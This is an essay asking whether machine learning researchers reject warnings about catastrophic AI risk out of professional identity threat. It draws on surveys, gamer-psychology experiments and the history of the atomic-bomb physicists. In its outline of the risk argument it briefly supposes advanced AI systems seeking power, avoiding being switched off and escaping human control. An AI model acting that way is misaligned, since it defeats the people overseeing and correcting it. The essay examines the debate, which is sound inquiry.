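# Do machine learning researchers dismiss AI risk to protect their field and their self-image?

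## The claim that researchers are defensive, and how it can be tested

For decades, and far more often since the 2010s, people inside and outside the field have warned that machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, or even human extinction. Many machine learning researchers think this is wrong, or too speculative to bother with, and they usually give technical reasons. Some of the people who worry suspect that researchers also reject the warnings partly because of what the warnings imply about the researchers themselves.

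Yoshua Bengio stated the suspicion clearly in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, had recently come to take the risk seriously. He wrote that accepting it means questioning one's role and the value of one's work. Most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing something useful, so it hurts to think they may have helped build something destructive. "Human nature will lead us towards brushing aside these thoughts," he wrote, or towards reassuring arguments.

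Two terms make this easier to discuss. *Professional identity* is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a profession and believing in its worth. An *identity threat* is information implying that one's group, or one's work in it, is harmful or incompetent. The *defensiveness hypothesis* is then the claim that identity threat is part of why machine learning researchers reject arguments for catastrophic AI risk. The reasoning behind it runs roughly like this:

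1. Arguments for catastrophic risk threaten the professional identity of machine learning researchers.
2. People discount claims that threaten an identity they care about.
3. Machine learning researchers discount arguments for catastrophic risk.
4. So identity threat explains part of the discounting.

All three premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because researchers might discount the arguments for some other reason, for instance because the arguments are bad. The premises only identify a possible cause, which has to predict who objects, and how, better than other explanations do.

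Premise 3 is also too strong. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had either at least a year of postgraduate work in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper. About one in ten of those he emailed replied. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so a fair number must have agreed with both. Any explanation therefore has to account for widespread doubt among researchers, rather than a rejection of AI risk by the whole field.

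### Money, reputation and self-image

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the claim most bluntly in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He lists career, reputation, funding, prestige and stock options among the reasons AI developers find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and he quotes Upton Sinclair's line that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

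That list combines threats to funding, reputation and self-image, which a researcher can face separately. The threat to funding is the simplest. Yampolskiy reports that a paper on deliberately malicious AI led senior researchers to contact its authors, out of fear that it would affect the field's future funding. Reputation is what outsiders think of the field, and self-image is what researchers privately think of themselves. A retired professor has no grant to lose but may have forty years of work to regret. A young engineer with stock options may feel no attachment to the profession and still stand to lose a lot of money.

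Reputation and self-image are part of identity in the sense above, but funding is ordinary self-interest, so proof that money sways researchers would not by itself confirm the defensiveness hypothesis. The three motives should also produce different patterns. If money matters most, doubt about the risk should track income. If reputation matters most, researchers should admit more worry in private than in public. If self-image matters most, their doubt should persist even in an anonymous survey, because they would be protecting their view of themselves rather than how others see them.

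Yampolskiy also passes on a fourth idea, from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that the mere prospect of being outdone by superintelligent machines threatens people's self-worth. That may be true, but it applies to anyone who takes pride in being clever, so it gives no reason to expect machine learning researchers in particular to resist.

### What an objection would have to deny

The common argument for AI risk starts with people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If nobody solves the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, a very capable system may end up with goals that nobody chose. The next step is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and avoid being switched off, because both help with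 nearly any goal. If people then fail to correct the system in time, the outcome could be extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, which writers on the subject call existential risk.

A *substantive objection* gives a reason for denying one of these steps or the inference from them. "A drive for self-preservation doesn't just appear, someone has to program it in" is an example, whether or not it is correct. A *defensive objection* protects the field or the speaker without addressing the steps. "This kind of talk will get our funding cut" is an example, and it may well be true.

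### The gamer studies

Research on video games offers a useful model for premise 2, the claim that people discount what threatens their identity. *Gamers against science* (2014), by Peter Nauroth, Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues, reports three studies of regular players. Nauroth's thesis, *Group-based science rejection* (2015), lists the sample sizes as 347, 97 and 199. The more strongly people identified with "gamers" as a group, the more they devalued research suggesting that violent games have bad effects. A feeling that such research stigmatises gamers explained much of the effect, and in one study so did anger. Prior opinions and playing habits did not explain it. Strongly identified gamers also extended their low opinion of a single study to the whole field.

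*Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, the follow-up by Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), shows the design more clearly. In its main experiment, 655 people recruited through a university mailing list read two short research summaries, one reporting that violent games increase aggression and the other that they don't. One summary described a behavioural test and the other described brain scans. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so the brain scans supported the unwelcome result for some participants and the welcome one for others.

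People who identified more strongly with gamers tended to give worse ratings to the study that found harm. The correlation was modest, at .29, and accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings. For the study that found no harm, the correlation was effectively zero (-.04). The comparison is still a good one because the same people judged the same kinds of evidence and were stricter only when the result went against their group.

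A further experiment with 459 people tried to eliminate the effect. Participants first solved some easy anagrams and then read the study that found harm. The researchers told some of them that gamers had scored above average, told others that they personally had, and told the rest nothing. Among those told nothing, each extra point of identification as a gamer on a six-point scale raised the odds of posting a purely negative comment by about 70%. Among those told that gamers had done well, identification no longer predicted negative comments. Participants who were praised personally posted somewhat fewer negative comments regardless of how strongly they identified as gamers, but identification still predicted who posted them.

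This experiment is the strongest evidence in the series that group pride causes the defensiveness, because the feedback was assigned at random. However, the feedback changed what people posted but had no detectable effect on how they rated the study, so the experiment is better evidence about public criticism than about private belief.

Some of this plausibly carries over to machine learning researchers. The last study in Nauroth's thesis used a "minimal group" design, in which the groups have no history and mean nothing outside the laboratory, and participants still saw the researchers behind threatening studies as incompetent and untypical of scientists. So the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to games. In *Gründe und Konsequenzen einer verzerrten Darstellung und Wahrnehmung sozialwissenschaftlicher Forschungsbefunde*, Gollwitzer, Rothmund and colleagues (2014) suggested that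 teachers might react in the same way to unflattering research on schools. That would extend the idea from a hobby to a profession, but they did not test it.

In other respects, the findings about gamers apply poorly to machine learning researchers. The gamers were laypeople, and few of them could judge a brain-scan study, whereas a machine learning researcher knows a great deal about the systems in question and may have excellent reasons for doubt. Expertise might protect against motivated reasoning or make people better at it, and studies of laypeople can't show which. The risk argument is also presumably harder for researchers to hear than violent-game research is for gamers, because it describes them as the makers of a harmful product rather than as people the product has made worse. Finally, the gamers were judging finished experiments, while the risk argument is largely a forecast,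 which leaves more room for both honest disagreement and wishful thinking.

An experimenter could run a similar test on researchers by measuring how attached each one is to the profession, then handing out two equally good papers, one arguing that advanced AI will be dangerous and one arguing that it will be safe. The main difficulty would be matching the papers' quality.

### Other reasons to doubt the risk

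The simplest alternative explanation is *technical judgement*, meaning that researchers have examined the argument and think a step in it fails. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of contradictory conclusions. Around 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. For example, Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

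This fits technical judgement well, but it doesn't exclude defensiveness. Someone who wanted to feel better about their work would adopt a rosier forecast rather than argue that extinction is fine. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and many of the guests are not machine learning researchers. Comparing researchers with the same technical background would separate the two explanations. If technical judgement explains their views, their worry should change with the evidence about what AI systems can do, whatever they have at stake. If defensiveness matters, the researchers more attached to the profession should worry less.

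Another possible explanation is *unfamiliarity*. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew the term better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (-.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Worry may partly explain familiarity, since people who already worry read more about the subject. The sample also included some AI safety researchers, who are both well read on the subject and worried, and they alone could account for much of the correlation.

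Explaining the argument for AI risk should raise researchers' concern if they dismiss it mainly out of unfamiliarity, but should do little, or prompt new objections, if they are mainly defensive. Field had participants read a short passage, and their views shifted slightly, by too little to distinguish from chance. This counts somewhat against the unfamiliarity explanation, and Field mentions defensiveness as one possible reason for the result. But a few minutes of reading may be too little to change views even if unfamiliarity is the main cause.

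An AI researcher writing in New Scientist, in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), attributed his colleagues' lack of concern mainly to culture and history. In his account, after several waves of hype came to nothing, and some ended in collapses of funding, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. If memory of past hype explains their lack of concern, they should doubt promises of machine scientists as readily as warnings of machine rebellion, whereas defensive researchers would doubt only the warnings.

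The same writer thought that researchers were too quick to write off outsiders as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. If this *distrust of the messengers* explains the resistance, researchers should be much more receptive to the same argument when it comes from a respected insider. If defensiveness explains it, the speaker shouldn't matter much, because the argument has the same implication for their work. Field's readers did rate an extract by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, as the most convincing of the four texts, but the differences were small. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because the minimal-group study suggests that a threatening message itself makes its author look incompetent, so the distrust may be a result of the threat.

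*Greater concern for present harms* is easier to distinguish from defensiveness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk, who in June 2023 questioned how much attention such worries deserve. People who hold this view tend to criticize the field harshly, accusing it of discrimination, of feeding misinformation, or of serving companies that behave badly. A defensive researcher would be expected to play down both present and future harms, so someone who dwells on present harms is unlikely to be defensive.

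Lastly, *optimists may choose the field*. People who expect AI to go well are more likely to spend their careers on it, just as people who expect it to go badly are more likely to become safety researchers. Field's respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Self-selection could produce that whole gap without any defensiveness. If so, new students would be about as unworried as their professors, whereas defensiveness would make researchers less worried the longer they work in the field. This comparison is imperfect, because older researchers also differ from younger ones in what they remember.

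### Four questions for sorting objections

Motives are mostly out of sight, but what people say is on record. Four questions help to sort it:

1. Does the objection deny a premise of the risk argument, or the step from premises to conclusion?
2. Would the speaker apply the same standard of evidence to claims about AI's benefits?
3. When someone answers the objection, does the speaker engage with the answer or just bring out a different objection?
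4. Does the objection address the claim, or the person making it and the effect on the field?

None of these tests can be applied mechanically. Researchers mostly object in interviews, posts and short articles, where people skip steps. (The 2025 paper that cites Gebru found hardly any scholarly work that sets out the full sceptical case.) Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in the podcasts they studied rested on at least one unstated premise, so a missing premise is weak evidence of evasion. Researchers can also have good reasons to object without disputing any premise of the argument for AI risk. For example, "climate change matters more" is a judgement about priorities that protects nobody in particular.

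The standard-of-evidence question is probably the most informative, because it most closely resembles the gamer experiment's design. Gollwitzer and colleagues describe what the psychologist Geoffrey Munro called the "scientific impotence excuse", in which people respond to an unwelcome finding by saying that science cannot study the topic. An AI researcher would be doing something similar if they told critics that nobody can predict where AI is going while telling funders that it will cure cancer.

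Researchers can switch objections without being defensive. In the analysis by Koçak and colleagues, LeCun's case against catastrophic risk consists of three parallel arguments for the same conclusion, so if one fails, he can reasonably move to another. Switching is worrying when the speaker never acknowledges the answer to an objection and raises the next one only because the last stopped working.

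Some of the objections in Yampolskiy's long catalogue clearly don't bear on whether AI risk is real. One is that people who worry about AI safety don't write code. Another is that it would be better to keep quiet, since public worry could cost the field its funding.

Sorting objections by their content will miss some defensiveness, because a defensive motive can produce substantive objections. When strongly identified gamers attacked the unwelcome study in their comments, their extra criticism was about its method, such as too few participants or a poor design. They were no more likely than others to call the authors incompetent or the conclusion nonsense. Sorting can also mistake tiredness for defensiveness, when somebody with sound technical reasons is tired of the subject and is just rude about the people who raise it.

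### "AGI is too far away to worry about"

This objection can be made against either side. Field put a version of it to his respondents, and 42% agreed. Academics agreed slightly more than people in industry. The reverse would be expected if money alone explained their answers, but fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry.

In this sentence, "far away" is a forecast that bears directly on the capability step of the risk argument. "Not worth worrying about" also depends on an assumption about how long the safety work will take. Yampolskiy disputes the latter claim, replying that if making AI safe takes even longer than making it powerful, a distant date is no reason to wait.

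Suppose a researcher says that current methods can't plan or reason reliably, that fixing this will take several breakthroughs, and that two decades is enough time for the safety work. She describes the same limits and timeline when she tells funders about the benefits, and she can name a result that would change her mind and does change it when that result arrives. Her objection is substantive even if she turns out to be wrong. Bengio once believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but in 2023 he shortened his estimate to between 5 and 20 years after seeing what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do.

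Suppose that another researcher uses the same words. In grant applications and product launches he describes human-level AI as close, and he moves the date further away only when someone mentions danger. When he is shown a system that does what he had called impossible, he says that we could always switch it off, and doesn't mention his earlier forecast again. He is using the words to protect something. We can't tell the two researchers apart from the words alone, so we need a record of what each of them said to other audiences and at other times.

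### What a motive cannot show

Even if identity threat explains a good part of the resistance, it doesn't follow that the resisters are mistaken, since people can be right about something they want to be true. Someone who judges a belief false because of where it came from commits what logicians call the genetic fallacy.

The gamers, for example, had a motive for criticising violent-game research, as the experiments showed, but their criticism was at least partly right. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, has described good-quality studies that failed to replicate the effect of violent games on aggression, and a common error in which researchers compared games that differed in more than their violence. In a published dialogue between Sørensen, Elson and Tobias Rothmund, who was one of the researchers behind the gamer experiments, one speaker cites a re-analysis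 of the field's main summary study as grounds for growing doubt about that link.

Researchers' motives matter when a reader can't check the technical argument and relies instead on the fact that most experts seem unworried. That is testimony, and it should carry less weight when it comes from people with something to lose. An argument laid out in full can be judged without knowing who wrote it, because anyone can examine its premises. Even *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a forum post devoted to motives such as self-interest and self-censorship, grants that there are rational arguments for dismissing these risks.

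The same discount applies to people who have built careers on warning about AI, because their funding, standing and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real. Gollwitzer (2014), in *Selective Search for and Evaluation of Research*, reported the opposite of the gamer result. After something had threatened the value they placed on nonviolence, people who held it sacred sought out findings that violent games do harm. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptic's post, similarly attributes the alarm of leading AI scientists to motivated reasoning on top of a general foreboding about the future.

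Yampolskiy's own paper would not fully pass the standard-of-evidence test. When sceptics point out that most AI researchers are unworried, he answers that truth is not decided by vote. Yet a few pages earlier he defines denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, by which he mostly means the consensus among AI safety researchers. Bengio is more even-handed. He asks people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to look at the emotions behind their certainty.

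## The physicists who built the atomic bomb

The physicists who built the atomic bomb are the usual example of how scientists behave once their own field becomes dangerous. The comparison tends to confuse whether they disbelieved the danger with whether they accepted responsibility for it. The defensiveness hypothesis is mainly about disbelief. The physicists were fairly good at recognizing the danger, but they found it much harder to accept responsibility.

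### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that nobody should expect useful power from splitting atoms. *Marsh of Science* (1933), a short cable in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported that experiments had shown such hopes to be moonshine. Writers have used the remark ever since as an example of an eminent scientist being badly wrong about his own subject.

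Rutherford's remark was sensible in context. Physicists of the time split atoms by firing protons at them from an accelerator, which used far more energy than the reactions released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends him well on these grounds, comparing the method to making antimatter at CERN and burning it as fuel. He also limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the day, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him.

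Rutherford was also dismissing a potential benefit, since the people he was correcting hoped for a new source of power. A physicist who wanted to raise his field's standing would have encouraged them, so Rutherford does well on the test of applying one standard to benefits and dangers. His private view is less clear. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. If so, he may have sounded more certain in public than he was.

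That same month the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a different method while crossing a London street. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, those could strike two more nuclei, and the reaction would grow by itself. Szilard patented the idea but couldn't find an element that behaved this way. In taped reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he said he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks after that letter, dated 21 December 1938, he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium.

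Szilard was the first to believe in the danger, but he gave up on the idea just before the discovery that proved him right. Anyone who followed only the evidence would have agreed with Rutherford for five years and then had to change their mind within weeks.

### Fermi's 10%

Szilard saw at once that splitting uranium might release neutrons, and that Germany might use the resulting chain reaction to make a bomb. He wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to keep any such finding secret. In early 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise this with Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate working on the same problem there, and Fermi replied "Nuts!"

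Rabi and Szilard went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if you may die of it. Szilard later thought that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while he took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

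This is Szilard's version, told years later, and it makes him look wise. But even in his version, Fermi engaged with the question. He gave a probability when asked for one, and he set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Nobody in the story disputes the 10%. They disagreed about what to do, which depends on how bad a bomb would be and how much secrecy would harm science. A survey that asked both men for their estimates might have found no disagreement.

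Fermi and Szilard went on arguing about publication. After both groups at Columbia had detected the neutrons in March, Fermi wanted to publish but Szilard and Edward Teller did not, and Fermi agreed to go along with the majority. Then news came that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had published the same finding, and Fermi decided further secrecy made no sense. Szilard thought Joliot would change his mind if the Americans kept withholding their results. The head of the department eventually decided in favor of publication, partly because he wrongly believed the results had already leaked. In 1940 Szilard asked Fermi to withhold a measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. Fermi lost his temper, but this time the department head sided with Szilard.

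Szilard's proposal threatened open publication, which is a large part of what scientists value about their profession. That may have made Fermi resist the proposal more than it deserved. But he also had a reasonable objection, since one group can't keep a result secret if another is about to publish it.

Concern for respectability mattered too. Columbia gave Szilard permission to experiment for only three months, and he wondered whether the department found his idea too fantastic. He had to borrow $2,000 to rent radium. In 1939 the person raising the alarm was the one who risked looking foolish, and this alone would have discouraged others from joining him.

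Szilard's precautions also helped to produce the weapon he feared. Because he took the German threat seriously, he drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed in August 1939. That letter led to the first government money for uranium research.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

The physicists also had to consider whether a bomb might accidentally ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can react and release energy if they collide hard enough. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might heat the air so much that this reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller had assigned the problem to Emil Konopinski. Konopinski showed that such a fire was "incredibly impossible", in Bethe's words, as quoted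 by undefined314, a physics forum user.

Konopinski, Teller and a colleague named Marvin wrote up a calculation of whether nuclear reactions in air could, at any temperature, produce energy faster than electrons radiate it away. A reaction can spread only if it releases more energy in each newly heated region than that region loses. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes instead of keeping the gas hot.

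Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three men deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would react whenever they touched and that each reaction would release a generous amount of energy. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In a fireball large enough to matter, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

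The physicists allowed for a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They called for further work because their argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

This is a good example of experts examining a claim that their own work could destroy the world. They stated the mechanism, made assumptions that made disaster more likely, and calculated the margin of safety. It also counts against a simple version of the defensiveness hypothesis, because Teller, who raised the alarm, was keener than anyone on building bigger bombs.

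There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the report. First, it dates from 1946, after three atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere, so it cannot be what reassured people before the first test in July 1945. Our knowledge of the wartime reasoning comes mostly from participants' memories. Second, the work was secret, and only colleagues on the same project could check it. Weapons designers did make serious mistakes of this general kind. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded in a test with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

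The answer was also convenient because it allowed the work to continue. Nobody knows what the physicists would have done if they had calculated a margin of 0.9.

### Staying, leaving and signing

By 1944 the physicists on the project understood what a working bomb would do to a city. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first, and late that year it became clear that Germany would not.

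Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked permission to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, taken from an essay he wrote about forty years later, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, but according to The New York Review of Books, he finally left because the German bomb project had ended.

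Rotblat asked why others had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was not a neutral judge of colleagues who had stayed, since he had chosen to leave. But none of the reasons he reports involves doubting that the bomb was dangerous.

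Some physicists never stopped to reconsider their work. The physicist Nina Byers (2002) recounts that Richard Feynman joined the bomb project because of Germany and, once Germany was beaten, forgot to ask himself whether he still had a reason to be there.

Dissent was more open at the project's laboratory in Chicago. Its main job, proving that a chain reaction would work and finding out how to make plutonium, was largely over by 1945. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) attributes the second thoughts there to time and distance, which people racing to assemble the bomb at Los Alamos did not have.

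In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for the uses of their discoveries, but that nuclear weapons were too dangerous for that. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. Their main argument was practical. A surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and without an agreement other countries would need only three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

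The following month Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the same laboratory, arranged a secret ballot on what to do with the bomb. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
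| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Historians usually give Thursday 12 July. About two-thirds of the academic staff he polled took part.

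The result can be interpreted in more than one way. Almost three-quarters wanted some kind of demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender, and only 13% ruled out using the bomb as a weapon in that war. The most popular option is also ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a military base. These scientists knew what they had made and did not want to disown it, but most wanted to limit how it was used.

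Meanwhile, Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked for a ruling that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He softened the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), to attract more support. It accepted that the United States might use the bomb if Japan knew the terms of surrender and still refused them. It drew 70 signatures, including his own, only a few more than the first. At least a dozen of the signers worked in biology or health rather than physics or chemistry, and many others were junior staff.

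In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), Szilard reminded his colleagues that they blamed ordinary Germans for keeping quiet under the Nazis, and said that American scientists could protest without risking anything worse than official displeasure. He slightly underestimated the risk. A letter transcribed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945) shows that Groves was looking for evidence to use against him that same day. Officials later sorted the petition's signers into lists of "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that the lists were probably for reprisals.

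According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition was spreading quickly at Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites, until the military stopped it on security grounds. It never circulated at Los Alamos, because J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded Teller not to pass it around. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many scientists agreed with it.

### Who was entitled to an opinion

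Five days after Franck's committee finished, four of the project's senior physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, gave the government the opposite advice. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) they wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power had created.

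Franck's committee had said almost the same thing about its own competence. Its members did not claim authority on national policy, but they felt obliged to speak because they knew about a danger the public was unaware of. Both groups expressed this modesty, so it doesn't explain why they disagreed. The senior panel's modesty is also hard to take entirely at face value, because it follows a firm recommendation on a question of national policy. In August the same four men gave the Secretary of War their opinions on the future of national security, in a *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (1945). But officials had asked for their advice both times, and it was honest to say that it came from physicists.

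Teller gave a franker answer when he declined to sign Szilard's petition. "I worked because the problems interested me," he wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He called the work terrible and had no hope of clearing his conscience. But he thought that scientists had no special right to decide how the bomb was used just because they happened to have been employed to make it. He believed that responsibility belonged to the public, who would first have to learn the facts, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to teach them.

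Teller's argument has a serious democratic basis, since nobody had elected the physicists, but it fails as a guide to what to do in July 1945. The public couldn't take responsibility for a weapon it had never heard of, so the argument's effect was to leave the decision with a few officials. Social psychologists call a related effect *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less responsible for an outcome when many people contribute to it. The bomb project was well suited to produce this effect because it had many sites and rules against discussing one's work.

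Later in life Teller sometimes claimed that he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. *Martian Perspectives* (2012), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, compares that claim with the 1945 letter, and the two are hard to reconcile. This is probably the clearest sign of a threatened self-image in the episode. Teller came to remember his own part more favourably, though he never denied that the bomb was terrible.

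### "Sin" and what is "technically sweet"

After the war many physicists spoke publicly about what they had done. In September 1945 seventeen of them said they were horrified by the use of the bomb, according to a newspaper report headed *Scientists Horrified*. Others founded the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the organisation that became the Federation of American Scientists, and successfully lobbied to put atomic energy under civilian rather than military control.

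This movement combined conscience with professional interest. In October 1946, 109 natural and social scientists met at Harvard and unanimously opposed a military monopoly of the atom because, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Concur On Civil Control Of Atomic Power* (1946), it would harm scientific initiative. Warning about the bomb did not hurt physics, either. Governments spent heavily on the field after the war, and its leaders advised presidents. Scientists who admit that their field is dangerous also imply that it is powerful, which can flatter them.

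In a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin" and that they could not lose this knowledge. Some of his former colleagues resented being included. He did not say which act was the sin, and he never said he regretted building the bomb.

The argument resumed in 1949, after the Soviet test. Teller, Lawrence and others wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. A government advisory committee chaired by Oppenheimer unanimously opposed the programme, and most members thought America should never build such a weapon. In a separate statement, Fermi and Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed asking the Soviet Union to join in renouncing it. Four years earlier, Fermi had endorsed a statement that scientists had no special competence in these matters.

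President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Fermi then returned to Los Alamos in the summers to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe, who had also opposed it, joined the work and later said he had hoped to prove the bomb impossible.

In 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer explained how his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded. The design discussed in 1949 was poor and easy to argue against. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one, which was so "technically sweet" that Oppenheimer felt nobody could argue with it. He said that when scientists see something like that, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

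This suggests that the members' moral objection in 1949 depended on their technical doubts more than they realised. They meant what they wrote about evil and genocide. But while the weapon looked unlikely to work, they gave up very little by opposing it, and several stopped resisting once it became an interesting problem with a solution.

### How a weapons laboratory settles doubts

The physicists of 1945 had a few months to think about a new kind of weapon, while their successors made careers of designing such weapons in peacetime. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, studied these later physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

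Livermore's scientists had varied politics, and some were active churchgoers. Many had taken the job because it offered interesting physics, good equipment and more freedom than industry. They knew what their weapons could do, but they shared a belief that the weapons existed to deter war, so that nobody would ever use them. Someone who believes this can design warheads and sincerely think of it as work for peace.

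Newcomers picked up this belief gradually as they learned the job. The laboratory investigated their private lives before clearing them for secret work. The clearance marked them as part of a trusted group and made it harder to discuss their days with anyone outside it. Colleagues treated ethics as a matter of individual conscience, so they seldom debated it at work. Nuclear tests were especially important in Gusterson's account. A designer might spend years preparing for one, dreading failure, and a success brought relief and standing among colleagues. Gusterson compared the tests to rituals because each one gave participants the experience of controlling a frightening force, which made it easier to believe that people could control the whole arsenal.

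Gusterson's interpretation of the tests is open to question, since a successful test is also ordinary evidence that a design works. His study also can't separate training from self-selection, because people who found the deterrence argument unconvincing would mostly have refused the job or left it, and he would not have met them at Livermore. But he offers a kind of explanation that the defensiveness hypothesis, with its focus on individuals avoiding painful thoughts, tends to miss. A workplace can also supply a respectable answer before a thought becomes painful, and most people will then have no need to avoid it.

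### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who worry about AI often retell these stories. Stuart Russell uses the one about Rutherford and Szilard in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn against assuming that human-level AI is impossible because nobody yet knows how to build it. Bengio has also drawn on Szilard's example. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts the exchange over Fermi's 10%. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, used to answer questions about working on dangerous technology by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. The New York Times reported in 2023 that he no longer did so.

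The Rutherford story proves little about AI, because it was chosen for a sceptic who turned out to be wrong. One could equally pick the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The story does support the narrower point that "we cannot do this with present methods" is a weak reason for confidence about the next decade, even when it is true and comes from the best person in the field.

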